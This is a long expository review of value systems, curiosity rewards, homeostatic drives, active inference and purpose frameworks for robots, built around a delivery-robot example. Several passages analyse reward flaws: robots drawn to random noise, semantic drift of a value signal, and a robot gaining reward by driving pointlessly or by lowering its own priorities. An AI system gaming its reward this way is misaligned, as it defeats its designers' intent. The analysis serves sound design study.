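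The physical SAIL, a human-sized machine with two cameras, behaved similarly. After about five minutes of free exploration, it watched a moving toy for about 20 steps while the researchers rewarded it for staying. When they moved the toy to its left, the value of turning left increased. They had to limit the robot to fewer than 50 stored situations because people kept walking in and out of view.

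The weights determine how much novelty counts relative to approval, but the robot's preferences also change with experience. Suppose the delivery robot uses weights of 0.5 for punishment, 0.3 for positive reward and 0.2 for novelty. A familiar delivery that earns a "good" press has a value of 0.3. A new display in the lobby with a novelty of 2 has a value of 0.4, so the robot prefers the display. Once the display's novelty drops below 1.5, the robot prefers the delivery.

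A robot rewarded for prediction error can keep earning reward by watching a screen of random patterns, which stays hard to predict although there is nothing to learn from it. This defect is well known, and the toy experiment also illustrates it. In 2007, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner proposed rewarding learning progress instead, which is the rate at which the robot's prediction errors shrink. The table uses invented errors for the delivery robot.

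| What the robot attends to | Earlier error | Present error | Reward for error | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Lift doors | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Screen with random patterns | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

A robot that seeks error watches the screen, while one that seeks progress studies the lift doors until it can predict them and then moves on. The progress-seeking robot must compare errors within the same kind of situation. If it just compared its latest error with the previous one, it could turn from the screen to the empty corridor, see the error drop from 0.8 to 0.1, and count the drop as progress. Merrick describes a class of methods that avoid this mistake by grouping similar experiences before computing the reward.

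Oudeyer and his co-authors tested their method on a Sony AIBO robot dog, on a baby's play mat with objects it could learn to manipulate. The robot first spent time in situations that were easy to learn, then moved to harder ones, although nobody had programmed that order. It avoided situations in which it could learn nothing. The result supports using learning progress to organise practice, but the objects on the mat determined what the robot could practise.

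### Four value systems on a Lego robot

Few researchers had compared value systems under equal conditions, because each had its own architecture and measures. Merrick addressed this in 2010 by putting four value systems into the same network. The first layer groups sensor readings into "observation neurons", adding a new neuron when a reading is too far from all the existing ones. A motivation layer computes the reward for the current observation, and a final layer uses Q-learning to link observations to actions. The robot always takes the action with the highest learned value, so any exploration has to come from the value system.

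The robot, named the Crab, had one motor for its left legs and another for its right. It could sense the position and movement of each motor, and its own tilt and acceleration. Merrick ran each value system five times. Each run lasted 4,000 steps, or about half an hour.

She measured the robot's behaviour by its cycles. A cycle is a sequence of postures that the robot repeats in full at least once, such as lifting and lowering a leg. She defined stability as the share of the run the robot spent in cycles. She also counted the distinct cycles, measured their lengths and recorded how many times in a row the robot repeated them. She used the number of observation neurons as a measure of exploration.

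| Value system | What it rewards | Most common cycle length | Use of learned cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Situations that are new or that the robot has not met for a long time | 3 actions | Short periods, with up to three returns |
| Interest | Moderate novelty, with a penalty for the very familiar | 2 actions | Short periods, with up to three returns |
| Competence | Recurring situations in which the robot is still learning | 2 actions | Longer periods, usually once |
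| Random | A random number from −1 to 1 | 1 action | Mostly holding a posture |

All three motivated versions were significantly more stable than the random one, but on average they still spent more than half their time outside any cycle. Merrick found no significant difference among the three in stability or in the number of distinct cycles. Each version was run only five times, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

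None of the robots learned to walk. The interest-seeking version produced cycles of up to 106 postures, but they served no apparent purpose. Merrick's earlier, simpler robot, the Ant, had one motor for all its legs and had learned a walking cycle of ten postures. The Ant's competence reward initially treated the robot as competent at everything and punished it for keeping the same posture. On the Crab, that method led to about 600 observation neurons instead of about 300, and behaviour was very unstable early on. Merrick concluded that simple value systems of this kind had reached their limits even on the Crab.

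Stability alone is a poor measure, as one failed variant shows. Without the penalty for very familiar situations, the interest-seeking robot never moved, because its starting posture kept a tiny positive interest value while every untried posture had a value of zero. The robot still scored very high on stability because it repeated a single cycle consisting of one posture.

Roboticists often prefer interest-seeking to novelty-seeking because they believe it copes better with sensor noise, but the two did about equally well on the Crab. According to Merrick, this is because random readings rarely recur in the same form, so Q-learning has little chance to reinforce the actions that lead to them. With SAIL's simulated toy, however, the random images always appeared at the same viewing angle, so the robot could learn to look there. Noise is therefore most distracting when it comes from a fixed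 location, such as a screen in a lobby.

Later work has not solved the problem that a robot's behaviour can be orderly without being useful. Santucci, Oudeyer and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsically Motivated Open-Ended Learning in Autonomous Robots*, call the field mature, but the first open problem they list is how a robot can generate goals and learn skills that will help with tasks nobody has yet set. Yang, whose survey extends to 2025, still describes research on value systems for human-like intelligence in robots as very limited.

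### What a curiosity reward specifies

A novelty reward depends on the robot's past visits as well as its current location, so it doesn't give a fixed ranking of the locations in a building. Suppose each visit to a corridor halves its novelty. If the first visit to the north corridor earns a reward of 1, the second earns 0.5, and no function of location alone can give both values.

The reward becomes an ordinary function of the state if the state also records the present novelty of each corridor. The robot's location and these novelty levels determine the reward, and together with the next action they determine the new levels. The matching-sides task was made expressible in the same way, by recording the side used in the previous corridor. This method works whenever the enlarged state contains everything that the reward depends on and the rule for updating the state is fixed. For learning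 progress, the state has to include the settings of the robot's prediction program and its record of past errors. The drawback is again the number of states, since ten levels of novelty in each of twenty corridors give 10²⁰ combinations.

Merrick's Q-learning layer received only the current observation, not this enlarged state, so it learned values for a reward that kept changing. Her competence reward raises a further difficulty because it depends on the error in the same Q-values that determine the robot's actions. An enlarged state that includes those Q-values describes how the whole robot develops, but leaves no separate choice for a better planner to make. To turn the reward into a task that another algorithm could solve, a designer would have to separate the part that learns from the part that decides, and treat the learning part as part of the environment.

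With the enlarged state, the designer can see that the novelty reward favours variety in the robot's own history. Over four steps, alternating between the north and south corridors earns 1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.75 = 3.5, while staying in the north earns 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.875. The total is the same whether or not the robot carries a parcel, so information about the users' wishes has to come from another source.

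Many researchers accept this and treat curiosity as preparation for later tasks. *An Embodied Agent Learning Affordances With Intrinsic Motivations and Solving Extrinsic Tasks* (Baldassarre, Lord and colleagues, 2019) divides a robot's life into two phases. In the first, a simulated agent explores coloured objects without a task and learns the probability that each of its built-in actions will succeed on each object. In the second, it receives tasks, such as restoring an earlier arrangement of the objects, and its performance measures how useful the exploration was.

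This division fits well with expected utility, because exploration supplies the probabilities and the user supplies the utilities. Suppose the delivery robot has learned that it can push open the annexe door 70 percent of the time and the office door 95 percent of the time. If the user assigns a utility of 10 to a delivery in the annexe and 8 to one in the office, the expected utilities are 7 and 7.6, so the robot should go to the office first.

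### A value signal that loses its meaning

Rohde and Di Paolo, of the University of Sussex, question in *“Value Signals” and Adaptation* whether a robot should have a separate value module. They point to earlier simulations in which evolved networks with fixed connections each both acted and learned, with no separate part to judge performance. These examples prove that a value module isn't always necessary, though Rohde and Di Paolo acknowledge that the simulations don't show that brains or robots lack one.

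Their own experiment examined what the signal means. They evolved a simulated two-wheeled robot to drive towards lights while estimating how well it was doing. Its left and right sensors detected only whether a light was in view. The best-understood robot gave an estimate near 0 when it saw no light or only the right sensor was active, about 0.5 when both were active, and about 0.8 when only the left one was. The estimate followed the robot's actual closeness to the light very well, even though these rules seem absurd as a measure of distance.

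This happened because the robot turned right until the light came into view on the left, approached with the light mostly in view of both sensors, and then circled it anticlockwise, keeping it on the left. "Left sensor only" therefore indicated that the robot had arrived, but only for a robot that moved this way.

Rohde and Di Paolo then froze the estimator and let evolution adjust the three connections from sensors to motors, using the estimate as the measure of success. Light-seeking quickly deteriorated, and after 50 generations the robot was avoiding the light. It had evolved other ways to keep the left sensor active and the right one inactive. They call this semantic drift, in which the signal stays the same but the behaviour that gave it its meaning changes.

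In other evolved robots, the estimate fed back into the controller, and some of these robots needed it to seek light. But in those robots it relayed an inverted copy of the right sensor's signal to a motor. A technician who saw that signal rise near each light might mistake it for a judgement of success, although the controller used it only for steering.

The experiment is strong evidence against trusting a signal merely because it has correlated with success so far. It is weaker evidence against the robots that taste blocks, because conductance doesn't depend on how NOMAD reaches a block, so the innate signal can keep correcting the acquired ones. If the striped blocks began to taste bad, the robot could learn to avoid them. Rohde and Di Paolo concede that roboticists can design an experiment rigidly enough to fix a signal's meaning, but they argue that this gives up much of the flexibility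 value systems were supposed to provide. A dedicated sensor must also keep working. If dirt on the gripper made every block seem to conduct poorly, NOMAD would learn to avoid all of them, and nothing in the value system would reveal the fault.

They also draw on two earlier criticisms. The psychologist Julie Rutkowska argued that built-in criteria are too restrictive for flexible behaviour, and Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier, who support value systems, described a trade-off between specific and general value systems. With a signal for "parcel handed over at desk 12", the delivery robot would learn little else, while a signal for "something new happened" would hardly favour deliveries over other activities.

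### Brooks and goals in the eye of the observer

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who developed the subsumption architecture, went further and doubted that a robot needs any central statement of its goals. His robots consist of layers that each connect sensing directly to action. According to Yang, the layers run at the same time with no global memory, and a fixed order of priority determines which layers can override others. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), Brooks argued that only an observer attributes central representation or control to such a robot.

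A delivery robot built this way might have one layer that stops it near obstacles, one that follows corridors and one that turns it towards a charger when the battery is low. A visitor could reasonably say that the robot wants to charge before it finishes its round, but this preference is the visitor's summary of how the layers interact, and no part of the controller contains it.

A decision theorist can accept much of this, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires only that the robot's choices fit a utility function, not that the robot store one. The disagreement is about how to design the robot. With a layered controller, an owner who wants the robot to accept longer detours around people has no number to change, and must ask an engineer to alter the layers and test how they interact. Yang also considers behaviour-based robots best suited to simple behaviours and finds complex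 behaviours hard to achieve with them.

A further reply to both Brooks and the Sussex group is that removing the value module from a robot doesn't remove the need for someone to decide what counts as success. Brooks's engineers made that decision when they chose the layers and their order. Rohde and Di Paolo made it in a fitness function that scored light-seeking and the accuracy of the estimate. They report that they refined the accuracy score over a long process, and that even then automatic selection sometimes replaced solutions they thought good with less sophisticated ones.

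## Drives and set points in place of one utility function

An engineer specifying a robot's goals may not have to rank every outcome. The engineer can instead list a few variables and a target level for each, called a set point, such as a battery at 80 percent and an empty parcel shelf. This approach is modelled on homeostasis, the process by which an animal keeps its temperature, blood sugar and water within narrow bounds. The robot acts to reduce its drives, defined here as its distances from the set points, and nobody has to specify how many parcels an hour of charging is worth. But when two drives compete, someone does have to make that judgement.

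### Putting drives on a common scale

A robot can't directly compare low battery charge with a number of waiting parcels. In *An Adaptive Robot Motivational System*, Konidaris and Barto (2006) represent a robot's possibly conflicting goals as a set of drives with comparable levels, and let each drive's priority change during the robot's life. The drives produce reward signals that work with existing reinforcement learning methods for balancing several rewards.

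Suppose the delivery robot expresses each drive as a fraction of the worst case and multiplies it by a priority. The battery is 40 percent short, which gives 0.4, and five parcels are waiting on a shelf that holds ten, which gives 0.5. With both priorities at 1, the robot delivers. Then the office removes one of its two chargers, and after nearly running out of power several times, the robot raises the priority of energy to 1.5. The same shortage now counts as 0.6, so the robot charges.

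The common scale already contains a judgement about what matters, because dividing by the size of the shelf sets an unstated exchange rate between parcels and charge. If the shelf held twenty parcels, five waiting parcels would count as 0.25, and the robot would charge even with the old priorities.

Konidaris and Barto describe an experiment that they say demonstrates some of the framework's benefits. *Adaptive motivation in a biomimetic action selection mechanism* reports a more specific result from a minimal survival task, in which the robot's motivation adapted to how plentiful its resources were. The robot behaved more economically when conditions allowed, without endangering its survival. Its earlier adaptation also strongly affected how it chose between two resources when one was scarcer than the other. A delivery robot that has spent a month in a building with one charger might therefore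 keep hoarding charge after moving to a building with ten.

### A fax robot and a robot that danced

*Incorporating Motivation in a Hybrid Robot Architecture* (Stoytchev and Arkin, 2004) describes a robot much like the delivery robot. It fetched faxes on one floor of an office building. It had no arm, so it asked people to put the fax on top of it and press a button. Four variables between 0 and 1 influenced its behaviour. Curiosity and homesickness rose steadily with time, while frustration and anger faded. Each sound the robot attended to lowered its curiosity, so it eventually ignored a person who kept clapping at it, and then gave them a spoken warning.

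In one run, nobody was around to help. After about 110 seconds, the robot's frustration jumped, and its planner sent it to wait in the corridor. After about 170 seconds, its homesickness began to climb faster than usual. The robot went home without the fax, and its homesickness then returned to zero.

The researchers counted seven successes in ten runs and blamed the three failures on accumulated errors in the robot's estimate of its position. But they also report that the robot found help in four runs and gave up and went home in three, so the seven successes appear to include three runs in which no fax arrived. Going home satisfied the robot's drives, but the person waiting for the fax would have counted only four successes.

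In Stoytchev and Arkin's robot, the designers decided what each variable would trigger. In the 2010s, Castro-González, Malfaz and colleagues had a robot learn which actions reduced its drives, as described in *Learning Behaviors by an Autonomous Social Robot with Motivations*. The robot, Maggie, was a social robot at Carlos III University of Madrid that operated in a laboratory with a music player, a docking station and people. It had drives for energy, boredom, loneliness and calm, each with an ideal value of zero. Its "wellbeing" fell as the drives rose, and the change in wellbeing served as its reward. Each drive, together with stimuli such as the sound of music, determined the strength of a motivation, and the strongest motivation was part of the state the robot used for learning.

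Some of the drives conflicted. Dancing reset boredom to zero but required music, while switching the music off reset the drive for calm. The robot had to discover these effects, and to shorten the learning, the researchers had it learn about each object separately. They then corrected the value of each action for its effect on what the robot could do with the other objects. With this correction, Maggie learned to approach the music player, switch it on and dance. Ordinary Q-learning gave a high value to dancing but not to the steps that made it possible.

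The researchers also tripled the reward whenever an action improved wellbeing by reducing the drive behind the dominant motivation. After 700 iterations, approaching the music player had a positive value with this amplification and a negative one without it. The amplification sped up learning, but it also changed which behaviour is rewarded most. Suppose boredom rises by 1 at each step and a dance resets it. Without amplification, each dance gains back what the robot lost while waiting. With amplification, a robot that waits one step loses 1 and gains 3, an average of 1 per step including the dance, while one that waits nine steps loses 9 and gains 27, an average of 1.8. A robot that maximised its average reward would therefore let its boredom build up before dancing.

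### Thresholds that respond too late

Drives can also supply goals to a planner. In *Motivations for MADbot*, Coddington describes a system that creates a goal to recharge when the battery falls below a threshold. A separate importance value is meant to settle conflicts between motivations. The main example is a Mars rover that starts with 100 units of charge. In one version, the planner has no information about how much charge each action uses.

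In the example, a threshold of 20 units would create the goal to recharge only after the rover was stranded. If no other goal intervened, the rover would pass a recharge point with 40 units left and reach its last photographic site with 20. Taking the photograph would leave it with 15, and returning to the recharge point by the same route would take 20. A higher threshold would keep the rover from being stranded, but would also needlessly interrupt work close to a charger. Coddington's alternative is to model the motivations inside the planner.

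### Reward as the fall in a drive

A learning robot can avoid this problem if it learns which actions will lead to a shortage later. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, worked out the mathematics for animals. They describe the internal state by variables hᵢ with set points hᵢ*, and combine the distances from the set points into one drive:

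D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The exponents n and m determine how quickly the drive grows as the distances increase. The reward at each step is the fall in the drive:

rₜ = Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁

With a discount factor γ, the total reward is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ·(D₁ − D₂) + γ²·(D₂ − D₃) + …

D₁ appears twice, once multiplied by −1 and once by γ, which leaves −(1 − γ)·D₁. D₂ appears with −γ and γ², which leaves −γ·(1 − γ)·D₂, and so on. Collecting the terms gives

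total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)·(D₁ + γ·D₂ + γ²·D₃ + …)

Keramati and Gutkin prove this for paths that end at the set point, and it also holds for an endless run in which the drive stays bounded. The robot can't change its starting drive D₀, so to maximise its reward it must minimise the discounted sum of its later drives.

Suppose the delivery robot's battery is 6 units short and 4 parcels are waiting, and the drive is the sum of these two numbers, 10. One step of charging removes the whole shortage, and one round delivers all the parcels. A step of waiting adds 5 to the drive.

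| Plan | Drive at the start and after each step | Total reward at γ = 0.9 | Total from the formula | Total at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge, then deliver | 10, 4, 0 | 6 + 3.6 = 9.6 | 10 − 0.1 × 4 = 9.6 | 10 |
| Deliver, then charge | 10, 6, 0 | 4 + 5.4 = 9.4 | 10 − 0.1 × 6 = 9.4 | 10 |
| Wait, charge, then deliver | 10, 15, 6, 0 | −5 + 8.1 + 4.86 = 7.96 | 10 − 0.1 × 20.4 = 7.96 | 10 |

Without discounting, all three plans earn a total reward of 10, so the robot has no reason to hurry or to avoid running its battery nearly flat on the way. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that an animal must discount future rewards to stay stable. A robot's designer can instead penalize the robot for the drive itself at every step. The three plans then have total undiscounted penalties of 4, 6 and 21, and the robot again prefers to charge first.

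### What the shape of the drive changes

Keramati and Gutkin choose exponents with n > m > 1 to match several findings about animals. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for a single variable is its squared distance from the set point. As with McFarland's quadratic costs, charging is more rewarding when the battery is emptier, just as food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal. If the battery is 3 units short and no parcels are waiting, charging by one unit gives a reward of 9 − 4 = 5. If four parcels are waiting, the same charge gives a reward of only about 1.9. Keramati and Gutkin cite a similar effect in animals, in which hunger inhibits sexual behaviour. The effect could be a serious fault in an office robot, because a busy morning would weaken the reward for charging.

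The same exponents can make it worthwhile to charge before there is a shortage. Suppose the set point is 80 percent, the battery is at 80, and the next round will use 40 points. If the robot doesn't charge first, its drive is 0 now and 40² = 1,600 after the round. If it charges to 100, its drive is 400 both now and after the round. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted drives add up to 1,440 without the extra charge and 760 with it, so the robot should charge first. If the drive were just the distance from the set point, the sums would be 36 and 38, and the robot shouldn't charge first. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, agents similarly learned to raise their body temperature in response to a cue that preceded an injection of alcohol, which would cool them.

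They also asked whether an agent must experience dangerous states to learn to avoid them. They simulated 100,000 agents, each starting 30 units from the set point and moving one unit towards or away from it at a time. Over 1,500 trials, no agent strayed more than 61 units from the set point. The agents usually turned back early, because the punishment they had already received made them less likely to move further away. This is encouraging for variables that the robot can correct at any moment, but less so for a battery, because a robot far from its charger can't start recharging immediately.

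Later work on these ideas has mostly used simulations. In *Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots*, Berto, Costa and colleagues (2023) trained an abstract model of a mobile robot to balance its needs against preferences based on pleasure. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) applies homeostatic rewards to eating.

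### How far drives differ from a utility function

If the set points and exponents are fixed, drives are a cost function over internal states. A designer could give each state a reward of −(1 − γ)·D and get the same choices, because the initial drive D₀ is the same for every plan. The units and exponents still set the exchange rate between parcels and charge.

Unlike the mail robot's rewards, a drive has a bounded target. The mail robot earned something for every delivery, whereas a drive for an empty shelf gives no further reward once the shelf is empty. This protects against some kinds of excess, though the robot could also satisfy the drive by refusing new parcels. A utility function can also peak at a chosen level, so the bounded target is a choice about the function's shape. A designer can also move the target by accident. In Keramati and Gutkin's model of overeating, the reward for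 a meal is the reduction in the drive plus a bonus T for tasty food. If the drive is the squared distance from the set point and each meal raises the regulated level by K, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K). A designer who adds 50 to the reward for each 5-point battery charge, to encourage docking, has in effect moved the set point from 80 percent to 85.

Changing priorities are a more substantial difference. Cos, Cañamero and colleagues (2013) discuss how the value of the same outcome varies with an animal's internal state. A fixed utility function can account for this by depending on the robot's battery level, for example, as well as the outcome. Changing priorities can also fit into one function if they are part of the state and a fixed rule updates them, as with the novelty of each corridor. But the designer can't write the function in advance if a person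 changes the priorities at will or the robot derives new drives from a user's words.

Changing priorities can also corrupt the reward. Suppose the robot gives energy a priority of 1 by day and 2 by night. It loses 3 units of reward by using 3 units of charge during the day, then gains 6 by replacing them at night. It ends each day with the same charge but 3 more units of reward, so it can gain more by driving around pointlessly. The designer can stop this by treating a change of priority as a change in the drive. At nightfall, the shortage of 3 then counts as 6, so the robot loses another 3 and the daily total is zero. With this correction, the formula for total reward holds again, but the robot now does better whenever its priorities are low, which gives it a reason to lower them if it can influence them.

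### Preferences written as probabilities

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, does not use reward. In *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, Friston and Ao (2011) asked whether reward is needed to explain adaptive behaviour, and concluded that optimal policies correspond to prior beliefs about how the state of the world will develop. In *What is value*, Friston, Adams and Montague (2012) develop this idea with an agent whose model gives costly states a low probability, and which acts to make its observations as unsurprising as possible. The surprise of an observation *o* is −ln P(o), which is large when P(o) is small.

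A designer can turn utilities into such a distribution by making P(o) proportional to e^u(o), so that

u(o) = ln P(o) + constant

Keramati and Gutkin do the same for drives, making the probability of an internal state proportional to e^(−D), where D is the drive. The set point is then the most probable state, and the drive measures how surprising a state is.

In the corridor example, a quick delivery had utility 10, a slow one 6 and a collision −20. The corresponding probabilities are about 0.982, 0.018 and 9 × 10⁻¹⁴. The short corridor, with its 0.1 chance of a collision, has an expected log-probability of −3.02, and the long one has −4.02. The difference is 1, the same as between their expected utilities of 7 and 6, so the short corridor is still better.

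These probabilities express what the robot should bring about, and the designer must keep them separate from the robot's estimate of the facts. For example, a noisy battery gauge might read 30 percent when the preferred level is 90 percent. If the program treated the preference as evidence as reliable as the gauge, it would estimate the charge at 60 percent, and the robot might not go to the charger.

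Friston and colleagues show that suitable prior beliefs can reproduce any optimal policy, which makes reward maximisation a special case of active inference. In their first construction, the prior contains the state transitions that the optimal policy would produce. The designer needs the optimal policy to write this prior, so the construction proves equivalence but does not save any work.

A second construction is more useful, because the designer specifies only the desired final state and the agent infers the actions needed to reach it. Friston and colleagues illustrate it with the mountain car problem, in which a car must park on a hillside too steep for its engine, so it has to back up the opposite slope to gain speed. The simulation divides position and velocity into 1,024 states and allows five levels of acceleration. The agent's goal is a prior belief that the car will end up at the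 parking place with zero velocity. The agent already knows how the car moves, so the example does not show how well a robot could learn this.

Friston and colleagues also claim that prior beliefs can specify movements that no value function of states can, including the circular parts of walking and handwriting. Suppose the delivery robot should patrol four corridors clockwise. If it always moved to a corridor with a higher value, the values would have to rise with every move and yet return to where they started, which is impossible, as it was for the charging bays that the robot ranked in a circle. But their definition attaches rewards only to states. If the robot instead receives 1 for each clockwise move and the discount factor is 0.9, every corridor has a value of 10, a clockwise move has a value of 10 and any other move has a value of at most 9, so the robot patrols as intended. The claim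 is therefore correct for rewards on states, but not for the rewards on states and actions that reinforcement learning commonly uses.

### What information is worth

Active inference also gives the robot a reason to reduce its uncertainty. A common way to score a plan adds the two motives:

score = expected ln P(o) + expected information gain

The information gain measures how much the observations should change the robot's beliefs about the hidden state of the world. Suppose the robot thinks the director is equally likely to be in either of two rooms. A glance into one room shows which one the director is in, for an information gain of ln 2, or about 0.69. If the delay counts 0.5 against looking, the robot will look because the gain is larger.

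The robot will look even if it is going to leave the parcel with the same secretary whatever it sees. A robot that maximises expected utility looks only when looking might change what it does, so the extra term is a form of curiosity. It is more selective than SAIL's reward for prediction errors. A screen of random patterns in the lobby carries no information about anything else, so if the robot's model treats the patterns as noise, the robot gains no information by watching them.

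With the extra term, the designer also can no longer choose the unit of the utility scale freely, because multiplying all utilities by 10 changes how much a delivery counts relative to information. If the designer rescales the corridor utilities to run from 0 to 1, as for preference elicitation, the preferred probabilities become 0.45 for a quick delivery, 0.39 for a slow one and 0.16 for a collision. A quick delivery is then worth only 1 more than a collision, while the answers to two evenly balanced yes-or-no questions are worth about 1.39, so the robot would accept a collision to get them. If the designer instead multiplies the utilities by a large number, information hardly counts, and for a single choice the robot behaves almost exactly like one that maximises expected utility. A designer who uses active inference therefore has to decide how much information a collision is worth, which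 is not necessary in ordinary utility theory.

Drives are a simpler way to limit exploration. Jimenez-Rodriguez and Prescott (2023) simulated a robot whose controller imitates the hypothalamus and connected parts of the brain. The robot explores when it is satiated and moves towards a learned food source when it is hungry. A delivery robot built on the same principle would explore the building when its battery was charged and its shelf was empty.

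## Purposes supplied by the people who use the robot

A delivery robot with a full battery and an empty shelf is free to explore, but its drives give it no reason to practise with parcels instead of window blinds. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues argue in *A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework* (2024, revised April 2025) that open-ended learning is possibly "too open" in this respect. The robot may also start to behave in ways its users don't expect. The researchers propose that people give the robot purposes and let it learn the rest itself.

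A purpose is what a designer or user wants the robot to learn, do or avoid. It must not depend on any one domain, meaning a particular robot body in particular surroundings. For example, "every parcel reaches the person named on its label" makes sense in any office, but "parcel on desk 12" only makes sense in a building with a desk 12. Baldassarre and colleagues add that a ban on harming living beings could protect animals its designer had never heard of. This works only if the robot can recognise those animals as living beings, so even a domain-independent purpose depends on what the robot can perceive in each domain.

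### Sorting fruit in two shops

The framework has three levels. The first is people, who have purposes and, for each domain, concrete goals. The second is the robot, whose desires are its internal versions of those purposes. A desire that the designer built in, such as keeping the battery charged, is a need, and one that the robot later acquired from a user is a mission. The robot also forms its own goals for each domain, in terms of what it can observe. The third level is the domain, with its actual states.

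In the standard example, a person wants the robot to sort fruit into different containers. In one domain, bananas go in a basket and pineapples in a crate. In another, apples go in a pot and pears on a plate. Baldassarre and colleagues use the term "triangular alignment" for when the person's purpose and goal specify the same states of the domain as the robot's.

Suppose the apples and pears are all green, and the robot has understood "sort" as "sort by colour".

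| | Bananas and pineapples | Green apples and green pears |
|---|---|---|
| What the person wants | Bananas in the basket, pineapples in the crate | Apples in the pot, pears on the plate |
| Mission "one container for each kind" | Bananas in the basket, pineapples in the crate | Apples in the pot, pears on the plate |
| Mission "one container for each colour" | Bananas in the basket, pineapples in the crate | Everything in the pot |

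In the first shop, nobody could detect the misunderstanding by checking the containers, so a mission meant to work in every domain needs testing in more than one.

### The framework in symbols

Each purpose has an encoding space, a set of abstract descriptions *e*. For the mail, *e* might be the share of parcels that reached the right person. With *u* as the utility function over these descriptions, the purpose P consists of those whose utility is not zero:

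P = {e : u(e) ≠ 0}

A function *f* turns an observation *o*, such as a camera image, into a description. The goal G in a particular domain is the set of observations that *f* maps into the purpose, and each observation inherits the utility of its description:

G = {o : f(o) ∈ P}, with u(o) = u(f(o))

For a need, the designer writes the robot's utility function by hand. For a mission, an alignment function *a* translates the robot's description *m* into the person's, and the utility comes from the person:

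u_robot(m) = u_person(a(m))

If the robot had the right *a*, its missions would be correct by definition. But no engineer can write *a* down, because one of the two things it relates is in a person's head. Baldassarre and colleagues take the view of an outside observer who can see both, so their formula shows where the problem is but doesn't solve it.

Two details of the definitions need repair before a designer could use them. A purpose includes every description with a non-zero utility, so it also includes those with negative utility, which represent things to avoid. A collision with a utility of −20 is then part of a "goal", and the framework's simplest pseudo-reward, which is 1 for any observation in the goal and 0 otherwise, would train the robot to collide. Baldassarre and colleagues instead use a reward equal to the inherited utility in their worked scenario, which keeps the minus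 sign.

The definition of alignment also compares only sets of states. If the owner assigns a collision a value of −40 and the designer has built in a need that assigns it −20, both values apply to the same states, so the owner's purpose and the built-in need count as aligned. Yet that difference changed which corridor the delivery robot took.

The revised framework divides the task into four problems. Alignment means giving the robot the right desires, grounding means finding the concrete goals that serve them in a new domain, arbitration means choosing among desires, and competence acquisition means learning the skills. Baldassarre and colleagues describe three ways to achieve alignment. The designer can build the purpose in, or the user can express it in language. The robot can also infer it from examples of results the user likes, but this takes the user time and may not generalise.

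They also separate purposes that need one good result from purposes that need many. For "deliver this parcel", the robot only needs to be able to reliably reach one state the user accepts. For "learn to handle parcels", the user will name the specific jobs later, so the robot is scored on its average competence over all the states that would count. A robot that handles 60 of 100 kinds of parcel with a success rate of 0.9, and always fails with the other 40, scores 0.9 by the first standard and 0.54 by the second.

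### Setting priorities by watching the robot

When two purposes compete, the framework allows a strict hierarchy, a random choice weighted towards the more valuable purpose, or a single total. The total is

U = Σ πᵢ · uᵢ(eᵢ)

where πᵢ is the positive priority of purpose *i*. The random choice is unsuitable for safety. With the formula that Baldassarre and colleagues give, and its sharpness parameter set to 1, a robot for which keeping clear of people scores 5 and delivering scores 2 would still choose delivery about 5 percent of the time.

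They recommend shifting the balance between purposes by changing priorities rather than utilities, because utilities rank outcomes within a purpose. In an imagined scenario, a robot has a mission to be near a smiling person by day, with priority 10, and a need to recharge, with priority 2. By day it neglects its battery, and one night it disturbs someone who is asleep. The user lowers the mission's priority to 5 and gives closeness to people at night a negative utility. The robot then recharges when its battery is low and keeps away from the sleeper.

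The success of the first correction depends on utilities the user may never see. If being near the person has a utility of 1, the robot chooses to charge only when charging has a utility above 5 under the old priorities, or above 2.5 under the new ones. The change therefore has the described effect only if charging a nearly empty battery has a utility between 2.5 and 5. If both utilities have a maximum of 1, the robot neglects its battery both before and after the change. The second correction had to alter a utility because no positive priority can turn zero into a negative number.

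The scenario also relies on the user noticing the fault in time. Discovering a wrong priority because the robot disturbs someone's sleep is tolerable, but discovering it through a collision isn't. Romero, Bellas and Duro, in *An Autonomous Drive Balancing Strategy for the Design of Purpose*, had already proposed a way for robots to balance their drives automatically, but automatic balancing still needs a standard for what counts as well balanced.

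### Exploring near the objects that matter

A purpose can narrow what a robot practises before it has any specific task. Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025), in *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, tried this on a simulated robot arm at a table with a red, a green and a blue cube and two boxes. The user says, for example, "learn to manipulate blue objects". A speech recogniser converts the sentence to text, an object detector lists the objects on the table, and a language model picks the relevant ones.

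The arm then begins its practice near a relevant object. Its reward for exploring has three equally weighted parts. The first comes from LEXA, an existing exploration method that the system builds on, and is high where several learned predictors disagree about what will happen next. The second is 1 when the gripper is within 15 centimetres of a relevant object, and the third is 1 when that object is at least 5 centimetres above its starting height. A separate part of the program learns to reproduce situations from stored images, so the robot can later carry out a task given as a picture.

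Cartoni and colleagues tested the robot on 24 such pictures: 6 arm postures, 2 cubes to reach, 8 pushes and 8 cases of putting a cube in a box. They compared it with LEXA and with their own version of ALAN, a successor to LEXA whose code was not available. ALAN seeks changes in the surroundings and also starts the gripper near objects, but without regard to any purpose. The robot with a purpose did significantly better on tasks with the cube named in the purpose, and learned to put that cube in a box, which the other two systems had not begun to learn. It did somewhat worse with the other cube. All the systems performed similarly on postures.

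These comparisons use three training runs per condition (nine for LEXA), and Cartoni and colleagues give the success rates only in a graph. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the purpose from the effect of the new rewards. Putting a cube in a box requires lifting it, and neither rival received a reward for lifting. A version that rewarded lifting any cube would have shown how much of the gain came from choosing the right one. The robot also improved at pushing, which nobody rewarded directly, so its learning went beyond the two built-in skills.

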